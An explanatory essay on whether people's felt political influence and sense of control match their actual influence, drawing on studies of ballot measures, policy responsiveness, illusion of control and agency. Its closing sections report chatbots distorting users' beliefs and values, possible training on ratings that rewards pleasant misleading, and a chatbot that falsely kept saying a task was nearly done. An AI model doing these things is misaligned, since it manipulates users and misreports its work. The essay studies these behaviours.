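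A better test would ask people whether they would accept a trade-off, such as waiting an extra week for a scan result to have a human read it, or paying more for a phone without an AI assistant. Voters in some American towns have recently faced a similar choice.

### Votes on data centers

Data centers are the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They bring jobs and tax revenue, but opponents worry about electricity, water, noise and land. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts the ballot measures that American voters had decided by 13 November, and 46 of the 47 went against development. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists 41 measures on 3 November alone, 21 of them in Ohio. (Counts vary: an article quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data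 Centers* (2026) gives 45.)

The measures gave voters very different amounts of power.

| Kind of measure | Example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Granville, Ohio | No data centers at all |
| **Size limit** | Defiance, Ohio | None using more than 25 megawatts |
| **Future votes** | A community in Wisconsin | Voters must approve any development costing over $450 million |
| **Financing** | Clarksville, Arkansas (December) | Whether the city may issue bonds for a project, not whether anyone builds it |
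| **Advisory question** | A community in New Jersey | Nothing binding |

A binding ban is a clear case of actual influence. After months of controversy over a proposed data center, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban would have failed if about 4,500 of its supporters had voted against it, and only another vote can lift it. Voters in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, used the same kind of influence in the other direction when about 75% of them rejected extra review requirements for large industrial developments.

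Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that campaign groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions on races across the country with little success. In Georgia, where data centers' effect on utility bills had become an election issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996.

These votes are still a poor guide to how much influence the public has over AI as a whole. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, so 46 out of 47 doesn't show what the whole country thinks, although a poll in October found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new construction. Many voters were probably thinking about their water and electricity bills and had no view on AI itself. Some votes also came late. Katzenberger (2026) reports in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first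 anti-data-center referendum* that Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centers when it was already home to a large project. A company that can't build in one town may also build in another. Statewide pauses would be harder to avoid, and Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) counted at least 11 states considering them.

A voter in Granville could help pass the ban and still truthfully tell Pew that she has little control over whether AI is used in her life. The ban doesn't stop her bank or her doctor from using a data center in another state. But she might answer differently if a survey asked whether people like her can influence where companies build data centers. Researchers could ask residents that question in towns with an upcoming vote and in similar towns without one, then ask both groups again after the vote. On 8 December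 2026, Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a 180-day moratorium, and a week later Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on a ban on large data centers.

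## Does felt political influence match actual influence?

Felt political influence matches actual influence only loosely. Government policy in Europe fits the views of richer people slightly better than those of poorer people, yet people at every income level judge the political system similarly. They tend to call a government responsive when it agrees with them. The comparison is also uncertain because researchers disagree about how much influence ordinary citizens have, especially in the United States.

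### Estimating actual influence

A town vote on data centers has a visible effect, because the ballots decide the result. Voters rarely decide national policy this way, so researchers compare what people wanted with what their government later did. They collect old poll questions about specific proposals, such as a tax cut or a new nuclear power plant. They then estimate how many people at each income level were in favour, and check whether the government adopted the proposal within a few years. The simplest model is

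policy = α + β × support + error

Policy is 1 if the government adopted the proposal and 0 if it didn't. The slope, β, measures policy responsiveness. If β is 0.5, a proposal with ten more points of support has a five-point higher chance of adoption. The constant, α, captures how readily governments adopt proposals regardless of support.

β can be positive even when a group has no influence. Suppose 75% of cleaners and 75% of bankers want a new motorway, and the government builds it after listening only to the bankers. The cleaners would have got the motorway whatever they thought. Politicians can also shape opinion, as when a president persuades people to support a war before it starts. And an event such as an oil shortage can change the minds of voters and ministers separately.

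To deal with shared preferences, researchers either look only at proposals on which groups disagree or put several groups into the same equation:

policy = α + β₁ × middle-income support + β₂ × high-income support + β₃ × interest groups' support + error

β₁ shows how adoption varies with middle-income support when the other two variables stay the same. It measures influence only if the equation includes every important factor and the groups disagree often enough for us to tell their effects apart.

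### Gilens and Page

The best-known study of this kind is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 poll questions about changes in US federal policy, asked from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They used people at the middle of the income distribution to represent the average citizen, and people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans, to represent the economic elite. The slopes in the table are not percentages because Gilens and Page rescaled the data.

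| | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| **Average citizens** | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| **Affluent citizens** | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| **Interest groups** | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential when their preferences are analyzed alone, but their estimated effect drops almost to zero once the model includes the other groups. With the other groups' preferences held at a neutral point, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent citizens wanted a proposal and 45% when four in five did.

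Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". These citizens still often get their way, because they often want the same things as affluent Americans. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". But proposals with 80% public support succeeded only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes any change difficult.

The three groups together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in what government did. Gilens and Page suggest that better measures might show that elites have more influence, but they accept that much of policy may depend on things outside their model.

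### What the critics found

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) points out that the claim is about causes, but the preferences of the wealthy and the average person are highly correlated. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich people took the same side on about 90% of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so the rich had no clear advantage.

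When researchers count wins, small changes in how they define disagreement can change the result. Counting wins also treats 51% support as a preference for change and 49% as a preference against it. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns compared levels of support instead and found that even where middle-income and affluent Americans differ, policy ends up about where it would be if policymakers followed the middle and ignored the affluent. In a reply to Gilens, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns adds that a gap in support doesn't have to mean unequal representation. If 85% of the affluent and 70% of the middle want a bridge, building it gives most people in both groups what they want.

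The most serious challenge is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026). It concerns the practice, which Gilens had used in earlier work, of studying only proposals on which groups disagree. The example below uses invented numbers for four types of proposal.

| Proposal | Rich in favour | Poor in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
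| **A** | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| **B** | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| **C** | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| **D** | 50% | 70% | 40% |

The rich like policies A and B more than the poor do, while the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support from the poor has a ten-point higher chance of adoption. But the link disappears when an analyst combines all four policies. The chance of adoption then averages 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

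Enns found the same thing in Gilens's data. On the 723 proposals where rich and poor differed by more than ten points, the slope was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. After Enns adjusted for proposals the affluent liked more being more likely to be adopted overall, the slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The uncorrected method also implies that American policy ignores women, Democrats and independents, which is hard to believe.

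However, the corrected figures don't show that rich and poor have equal influence. In the invented table, the chance of adoption also rises exactly in step with support among the rich, so the numbers fit a government that ignores the poor. Enns simulated governments that responded to only one group, and the corrected method wrongly indicated that both had influence. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can neither show nor rule out responsiveness to a particular income group.

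Gilens and Page's own result doesn't depend on selecting disagreements, but preferences at the 50th and 90th income percentiles have a correlation of 0.94, which makes their effects very hard to separate. Gilens and Page put the correlation at 0.78 after correcting for errors that the two measures share. Enns thinks this correction is too large and finds that the results change with its size.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether any of this changes the political conclusion, since proposals that are more popular with the affluent than with the poor are still more likely to become law. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans,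 by $700 million. Because support was higher among the affluent, the statistical model predicts a better chance of adoption for this cut than for other proposals with 17% affluent support. But 83% of the affluent hadn't backed the cut, so most of them didn't want it to have a better chance.

They agreed that the data contain little information about the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page had argued that such people's views are a fair guide to those of the wealthy, whose influence is probably greater. That is plausible, but data on households at the 90th percentile can't establish how much influence billionaires have.

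The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence therefore lacks good support. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public support predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how people in rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that the poor were less well represented.

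### Policy and income in Europe

Explanations for unequal political influence in the United States often involve expensive election campaigns, weak unions and high inequality. In *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, where these conditions are milder. They pooled 1,958 policy proposals from 1960 to 2016. On the 740 proposals where support among middle- and high-income people differed by at least ten percentage points, ten points more support among high-income people went with a 5.4-point higher chance of adoption within about two years. Middle-income support made no detectable difference.

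Left-wing parties in government seemed to reduce this bias in three of the countries, and in Sweden they apparently removed it. In Norway, oddly, the bias appeared only when the left governed, but this result disappeared when Mathisen and colleagues limited the analysis to economic and welfare issues. They had no data on how much people cared about each proposal, so their analysis counts losing on a trivial matter the same as losing on pensions.

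Enns's criticism applies here too, because the comparison uses only proposals on which groups disagreed. Mathisen and colleagues also ran a second test on all the proposals, using the gap between high-income support (*H*) and middle-income support (*M*). But the gap merely rearranges the ordinary equation:

*b* × (*H* − *M*) + *c* × *M* = *b* × *H* + (*c* − *b*) × *M*

With no left-wing party in government, *b* is 1.16 and *c* is 0.30, so the weight on middle-income support is −0.86. Taken literally, this means these governments do the opposite of what middle-income people want. Mathisen and colleagues found similar negative weights in the ordinary equation and thought they were probably a statistical artefact, which rearranging the equation doesn't remove.

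Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, applied a simpler measure to about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. A group's score on each proposal was the share of its members who had favoured it if the government adopted it, or the share who had opposed it if the government did not.

| | Poorest fifth | Middle three-fifths | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
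| **Average agreement with policy** | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| **Proposals on which the majority got its way** | 40% | 51% | 48% |

On average, policy agreed with the views of the rich only 3.4 points more than with those of the poor, but the gap recurred in most countries, and the rich scored higher in 92% of the years. The middle did slightly better than the rich when measured by how often policy matched the majority view in each income group. Persson and Sundell found no link between the gap and a country's inequality, campaign finance rules, turnout or union membership.

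These figures measure whether people got what they wanted, not whether they caused it. Poorer people favoured change slightly more often (51% against 48%), which lowers their score whenever proposals fail. If governments had adopted three in ten proposals, for example, this difference would account for about 1.3 of the 3.4 points.

Elkjær and Iversen dispute the view that the rich dominate. In *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (2020), they examined both opinion data and who gains from taxes and public spending, and concluded that middle-class interests prevail over those of the rich. Measuring money makes sense because a household can feel the effect of a tax credit even if no pollster asked about it. But a benefit that serves people's interests isn't always the one they would have chosen.

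Public opinion may also influence policy mainly by ruling options out. Rosset, Poltier and Pontusson (2025), in *Unevenly Unequal Responsiveness*, found that support for progressive income tax and for more egalitarian unemployment insurance had grown in most of Western Europe since 2008. Tax policy moved in the same direction, but unemployment policy didn't. They describe public opinion as a constraint on policymakers, not a driver of policy. A constraint is still actual influence, but it can be hard to measure. If no party dares to propose abolishing state pensions, for example, pollsters may never ask about it, and the public's power to prevent it won't appear in any regression.

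### Judging government by one's own views

People seem to rate a government's responsiveness mostly by whether it shares their views. *Perceptions of policy responsiveness* (Hillen, Steiner and Landwehr, 2024) used two rounds of the European Social Survey, with almost 50,000 respondents living under 51 cabinets in 28 countries. Respondents rated how often their government "changes its planned policies in response to what most people think" from 0 (never) to 10 (always), and the average was 4.1.

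Hillen and colleagues compared each person's political views with experts' ratings of the governing parties' positions. They also measured how far each government was from the median citizen, who has as many people on one side as on the other. If people answered the question as asked, their answers should depend on the government's distance from the median citizen rather than from themselves.

People seemed to judge the government more by its distance from their own views than by its distance from the median citizen's. Across four issues, including redistribution and European integration, people whose views were furthest from the government's gave it ratings about 2.8 points lower than those whose views were closest. On these issues, the government's distance from the median citizen had no detectable effect on ratings. On the general left–right scale, greater distance from the median citizen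 did lower ratings, but only among people who were themselves far from the government.

There are two likely reasons. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so a man who hates a planned bypass may believe that the whole town does too. Or they may replace the hard question of what the majority wants with the easier one of what they want themselves. The Swedish survey experiment by Esaiasson and colleagues, which used invented decisions on immigration, gives some support to both. People thought politicians more responsive when a decision matched what they believed the majority wanted, but a match with their own wishes mattered somewhat more, and those wishes strongly influenced what they thought the majority wanted.

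The survey question may also hide some accurate judgments. A government whose original plans already matched what the public wanted has no reason to change them, so an attentive respondent could truthfully give it a low score. The survey also has thousands of respondents but covers only 51 governments, so any effect of the median citizen's views is hard to detect.

### Winners and losers

People who voted for a governing party rate its responsiveness more highly than other people do. Shaun Bowler found this in 25 countries, and Goldberg, Deiss-Helbig and Bernhagen found it in Germany. These voters usually agree with the government more, but the difference persisted when Hillen and colleagues compared people whose views were equally close to the government's. Winning seems to make people feel represented independently of the policies they get.

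Felt political influence is a poor guide to actual influence. Suppose two sisters vote for different parties in the same close election. The one whose party wins will probably get more of the policies she likes, but through luck rather than greater influence, because each sister had one vote and neither could have changed the result alone.

The sisters may, however, differ in influence as members of groups after the election. If the new government wants to keep farmers' votes and has given up on teachers' votes, a change of mind among farmers will affect policy more than one among teachers. A farmer who feels more influential than a teacher would then be right. Survey researchers can't tell this justified feeling from the pleasure of winning unless they also find out which voters the government is trying to please.

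### Income and class

Rosset (2022), in *Perceptions of (Unequal) Responsiveness and their Consequences for Electoral Participation*, found almost no sign that richer people see government as more responsive than poorer people do, though one might expect this if richer people have more influence. The data came from a 2019 online survey of 12 Western European countries and the United States. One survey statement was that public policies generally reflect the preferences of most citizens. More people agreed than disagreed with it only in Ireland and Switzerland, and the predicted answers differed by only about two percentage points between income groups.

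A large majority in every country surveyed thought that rich citizens have more influence over policy than others. The richest 30% were slightly less likely to agree strongly, but most of them agreed too. So rich and poor people both seem to believe that influence is unequal, which fits the direction of the European findings on policy. The survey doesn't show whether they have the size of the gap right, because it didn't measure how large they think it is. Someone who thinks the rich have slightly more influence and someone who thinks they run the country could both answer "agree".

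Class differences are clearer when surveys ask respondents about themselves. Line Rennwald and Jonas Pontusson studied responses to the old statement that "people like me" have no say, and found that working-class people felt they had less of a voice than people in higher classes. This doesn't contradict Rosset's result, because a surgeon and a hospital porter may agree that money buys influence even if only the porter concludes that he has none.

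Questions about "people like me" are therefore better for detecting differences between groups, while Rosset's questions measure what people think of the system. Hillen and colleagues also asked about the system, yet they found that people with lower incomes and most people with less education saw slightly less responsiveness. Their statistical model accounted for education and closeness to the government, and Rosset's did not, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable.

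Believing that political influence is unequal may also make it more unequal. In Rosset's survey, poorer people who thought the rich had more influence were less likely to say they had voted, while among the richest the belief was unrelated to voting. If the belief keeps poorer people from voting, politicians have even less reason to listen to them. But respondents answered the survey only once, and people who don't vote may adopt the belief to justify not voting.

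### When beliefs are corrected

Felt influence can also change without any change in institutions. Stauffer (2021), in *Public Perceptions of Women's Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy*, studied Americans' beliefs about how many women serve in Congress and state legislatures, which many of them get wrong. Both men and women who thought women were included had higher external efficacy. Stauffer then used a panel, which questions the same people more than once, to test how learning the actual number of women affected them. Efficacy rose among those who had underestimated it and fell among those who had overestimated it.

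Nobody gained or lost a representative between the two interviews, so the change in efficacy came from information alone. That information could have brought people's feelings closer to the truth. A woman who believes that women hold half the seats in a legislature, when they hold a quarter, may well overestimate how open it is to people like her. But the number of women in a legislature is only a rough indicator of how much influence women have over its decisions, so people who know the correct number can still misjudge that influence. Stauffer's result also means that a wave of news stories about newly elected women could by itself raise the level of felt influence recorded in a national survey.

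### Countries and decades

One citizen's effect on national policy is too small to measure, so comparing felt and actual influence person by person is nearly impossible. They can be compared across countries, where they don't match well. The Swiss felt the most heard in the OECD's survey and stood out for seeing their government as responsive in both rounds of the survey Hillen and colleagues used. Yet in Persson and Sundell's data, policy agreed with the views of poorer Swiss people only a little more than half the time, the lowest level they mention. Portugal was among the countries with the highest agreement, but the Portuguese rated their government below average for responsiveness in 2012, and many strongly agreed that the rich have more influence.

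The Swiss may still be right to feel that they have influence. They can force a referendum on a law they dislike, which gives them power over policy even when they don't use it. Agreement between policy and public opinion doesn't capture that power, because it measures only results. The Portuguese may also be right to feel that they have little influence, if their government did what they wanted for other reasons. Differences in how people use answer scales could also explain part of the pattern.

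Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Between the 2012 and 2020 rounds of the survey, perceived responsiveness rose considerably in Portugal and Ireland. In 2012 both governments were carrying out programmes of cuts agreed with international lenders and had little freedom to do what voters wanted, so the higher later scores are consistent with a real increase in voters' influence. But scores rose just as clearly in Estonia and Czechia, which had no such programmes.

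The United States offers a longer test, because black Southerners gained a great deal of actual influence during the long fall in external efficacy. Southern states had long used literacy tests and intimidation to stop black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests in most of the South and sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years. Politicians now had to compete for the votes of people they had been able to ignore.

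A gain like this can be hard to see in a national average. Black Americans were only about a tenth of the population, so even a 20-point rise in their efficacy would have lifted the national index by about two points, a tenth of what it lost between 1952 and 2000. White southerners also lost their near-monopoly on political power, and some may have accurately reported having less say. But they were a minority of the country, and white voters in states like Oregon lost almost no power.

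The gap in efficacy between black and white Americans is a better test than average efficacy. Its disappearance in recent surveys, though late, is consistent with a real gain in relative influence, but it doesn't prove that the two groups now have equal influence over policy. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in US Lawmaking* points out that the few earlier studies of race and national policy covered only a small set of issues, used broad measures of ideology or looked at votes in Congress instead of final outcomes.

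The American decline as a whole is even harder to check, because the polls that Gilens and Page analysed stop in 2002, early in the steepest part of the decline. Their data can't show whether Americans' actual influence fell too. Extending the data would mean checking what government did about hundreds of newer proposals.

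## Can people feel in control when they are not?

People can feel in control when they are not, especially when the result they want often happens for other reasons. Simple experiments with buttons and lights show this reliably, but two famous claims from the same research have failed to replicate: that choosing a lottery ticket makes people feel more likely to win, and that depressed people judge their control more accurately. Some AI chatbot users approve of conversations that have misled them. Others describe gains in control that nobody has checked but that are probably partly real.

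### Measuring control in the laboratory

Nobody can measure how much one voter changes national policy, but a psychologist can decide exactly how much a volunteer's button changes a light. The standard measure of that control, ΔP ("delta P"), is the chance of the outcome after acting minus its chance after not acting:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If the light comes on whenever the volunteer presses and never otherwise, ΔP is 1. If pressing makes no difference, ΔP is 0, and if pressing makes the light less likely, ΔP is negative. ΔP measures actual influence on a small scale, because it compares what happens when a person acts with what happens when she doesn't.

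Suppose a student plays 40 rounds and presses the button in 24 of them.

| | Light on | Light off | Share of rounds with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressed** | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| **Did not press** | 12 | 4 | 75% |

ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the light would have come on just as often if she had never touched the button. But in 18 rounds she pressed and the light came on, more than any other combination, so she may well conclude that the button works.

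People are good at detecting real control but consistently report some control when ΔP is zero, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. The error grows with how often the light comes on. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* calls this the *outcome density effect*. If the light came on in 25% of rounds whether or not the student pressed, ΔP would still be zero, but her estimate would probably be closer to zero.

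The same error could affect answers about government. A voter who usually gets the policies she wants, because richer people want them too, remembers many times she voted and got her way, but she never sees what would have happened if people like her had voted differently.

### Lottery tickets

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) introduced the term "illusion of control", which means expecting a higher chance of success than the odds justify. In the best-known of Langer's six studies, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Some chose their ticket, and others were given one. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back before the draw, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96 (Clark and Wohl, 2021, *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*). In another study, some people learned their three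 lottery numbers one by one over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% refused, compared with 32% of the others.

A high asking price doesn't prove that people expect to win. They may like the player on the ticket, or fear they would regret selling it if it won. Kühberger and colleagues also tried four times to repeat the result and failed each time, according to their 1995 article, which is quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

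*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, people either chose or were given three numbers between 1 and 6, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.49 among those who chose and 5.45 among those given numbers. Choosing also made no difference when people bet real money or picked between identical-looking chocolates.

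In some later experiments, a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, and people who chose their box did rate it as likelier to win than people who were assigned one. But when Klusowski and colleagues asked beforehand, people already favoured the box they went on to choose. Suppose 30 out of 100 people believe the middle of three boxes is lucky. If they can choose, all 30 take it and think they have the best box. If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only about 10 of the 30 get it. The choosers then seem three times as prone to illusion, although choosing hasn't changed anyone's mind.

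In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. They told participants that three boxes had equal chances. About 22% of people who chose a box still gave the boxes unequal odds, as did 22% of people who received a box at random and 21% of those who gave their odds beforehand. Superstitious people, such as those who think horoscopes are right too often for coincidence, were more likely to give unequal odds.

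Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they object that small guessing games with ordinary volunteers may not reflect real gambling, where people pick birthdays because those numbers feel special. The objection is fair for gambling addiction, and people with more gambling problems gave unequal odds more often in Monson's experiment. But simply having gambled in the past year made no difference.

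Clark and Wohl give a more convincing example: some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, although the machine has already determined the result by the time they are spinning. Gamblers who press the button and win can feel strongly that they caused the win. As in the button task, the feeling comes from an action followed by a result, and a company has designed the machine to create that feeling.

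### Depression and the light

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button that had no effect on a light and asked how much control they had. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had no control, while the others overestimated their control. This finding, which became known as *depressive realism*, suggested that feeling in control might be a healthy illusion.

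The depressed students may have been more accurate because they pressed the button less often, rather than because they had better judgment. People who press less see the light come on after a press fewer times, and they learn more about what happens when they do nothing.

Another explanation is that people count the pauses between rounds, when they can't press the button and the light never comes on, as occasions when they didn't press. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that the effect appeared only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. If the student in the table counts 20 pauses this way, the light came on in 12 of the 36 occasions when she didn't press, or 33%, and ΔP is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. By this calculation, which includes the pauses the experimenters left out, the students who reported some control were right.

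Amelia Dev and colleagues later repeated the task with 134 students and about 250 people online, varying how often the light came on and whether the button worked. Depression made little difference among the students. Online participants with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 finding, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.

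The outcome density effect doesn't depend on any link with depression. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* found in two experiments that people felt more control over a light bulb when it lit up more often, and that those who felt more control kept trying for longer once the rewards dwindled. Persistence helps if the rewards come back, but a gambler who persists loses more money. A false sense of control can also help directly. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. They panicked less if they had a dial that they thought would reduce the gas, even though it did nothing.

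### Where the sense of agency comes from

People in button experiments stop to judge how much control they had, which *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* calls a judgement of agency. In daily life, people mostly just feel that they did something, which the paper calls a feeling of agency.

One explanation is that the feeling of control comes from prediction. When a woman reaches for a light switch, her brain predicts what she will see and touch, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the action and its effect feel like hers. *The Forward Model* applies the same idea to tickling. A person's own touch tickles less than someone else's because the brain has already predicted it.

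The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people infer afterwards whether they caused something. *Action and perception in social contexts* explains that they do this by comparing what they intended with what happened. If a man thinks of raising his arm and it then goes up, he concludes that the thought moved it. In Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's model, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the movement, so his conclusion can be wrong.

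Both explanations allow for mistakes. Suppose a man is about to end an email with "see you soon" when the software suggests "can't wait to see you", and he accepts it. The suggestion is close enough to what he intended that it may feel like his own, though he would not have written anything so warm himself.

### Intentional binding

When asked how in control they feel, people may give the answer that makes them look competent. Researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring how people perceive time. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original method, in which volunteers watch a clock hand that makes a full turn about every two and a half seconds.

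1. They press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was.
2. They hear a tone without pressing anything and report where the hand was.
3. They press the key, the tone follows, and they report the time of the press or the tone.

When the press causes the tone, people usually place the press slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when each happens alone. This apparent shortening is called *intentional binding*. If the true gap is 250 milliseconds, and a volunteer places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 too early, the gap seems to last 190. (These numbers are invented.)

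According to *Beyond the "urge to move"*, the main evidence that binding reflects agency is that it disappears when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* criticizes the methods of that research and cites newer studies that found about as much binding without an intended action. In some of the magnetic-pulse studies, the gap even seemed longer than it was, which is hard to explain by a lack of intention alone. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* notes that binding occurs whenever people link a cause with its effect. If so, binding may show that a volunteer thinks the key causes the tone, but not that she feels responsible for it.

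### Handing tasks to machines

Bruno Berberian and colleagues measured both binding and reported control in a 2012 flight simulator study. Participants steered an aircraft around obstacles with varying amounts of help from automation. As the automation took over more of the task, binding weakened and participants reported less control. Because the two measures agreed, the result doesn't depend on how we interpret binding. The participants were also right that they had less control.

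But automation doesn't always reduce people's sense of control by much. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people at an American university to imagine using four household robots and to rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. The table shows the study's model estimates of how far the ratings fell below those for a robot that people steered themselves.

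| Robot | Fall in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| **Acts alone after the user has taught it** | 0.9 points |
| **Acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it** | 1.9 points |
| **A hired professional steers it remotely** | 2.0 points |

The first two robots both act alone, but people felt much more in control of the one they had taught. Having somebody else in charge mattered more to them than having a machine do the work.

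In *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency* (Vernhout, Marien and colleagues, 2026), people imagined everyday situations, such as planning a holiday, in which an institution made some of their decisions. Felt agency fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale when the institution decided what to do, by 1.6 when it decided how and by 1.4 when it decided when. In a second experiment, telling people that reaching the goal would let them enjoy their freedom didn't reduce this loss of agency.

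These results suggest that chatbots can take over much of a task without making people feel less in control. A woman who asks for a polite email turning down an invitation has decided what to do, even if the chatbot chooses every word. This is only a guess, because the results come from imagined robots and institutions. People may also feel in control without choosing the goal. Ride-hailing drivers can feel in control because they make many small choices, even though the company sets their pay.

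Few studies cover longer periods of use. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) found 22 studies that measured people's autonomy or agency with robots. Most covered a single task or interface, and hardly any covered the rest of people's lives.

### Conversations that mislead

Some chatbot users also let the chatbot choose their goals, repeatedly asking it "what should I do". Sharma and colleagues found this in many of the Claude conversations that worried them most. They call a person *situationally disempowered*, to a greater or lesser degree, when she believes things that aren't true, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

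Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife when she doesn't really believe it should come first. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her view. This test differs from ΔP because her comment might well change the council's decision, but in a direction she doesn't want. The definition also leaves out most lost skills. For example, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

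Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate how far each of their 1.5 million conversations, from one week in December 2025, could lead to any of the three. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

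The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones.

The transcripts also contained signs that some users had been harmed. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back to tell it.

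To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs up for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | Above average | Above average |
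| **Value judgments not their own** | Above average | Well below average |
| **Actions against their values** | Above average | Well below average |

Users who had adopted false beliefs seem not to have known it. Many thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The low ratings in the other two rows are less informative than they look, because researchers often recognised those harms from the user's expressions of regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is likely to give it a thumbs down. Users who acted against their values without realising it would not appear in that column.

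Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots, which could teach the chatbots to mislead people in ways they find pleasant. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers are better. Selecting the answers it scored highest on 360 invented prompts did not raise the rate of disempowering answers by much, which is mildly reassuring about that one model, but it did not lower the rate by much either.

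### Users who shrug off errors

Errors don't necessarily make people feel less capable with a chatbot. In 2025, Beacock and colleagues, from Google's Jigsaw unit and elsewhere, interviewed 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore for about two hours each, at home or at work. An American business owner said she had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had taken her from fulfilling "60 percent" of her potential to more than 80.

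A chatbot gave a medical student investment advice based on a made-up figure, and he laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like him decide whether to use chatbots by weighing how much more capable they feel against the consequences of mistakes, not by how much they trust them.

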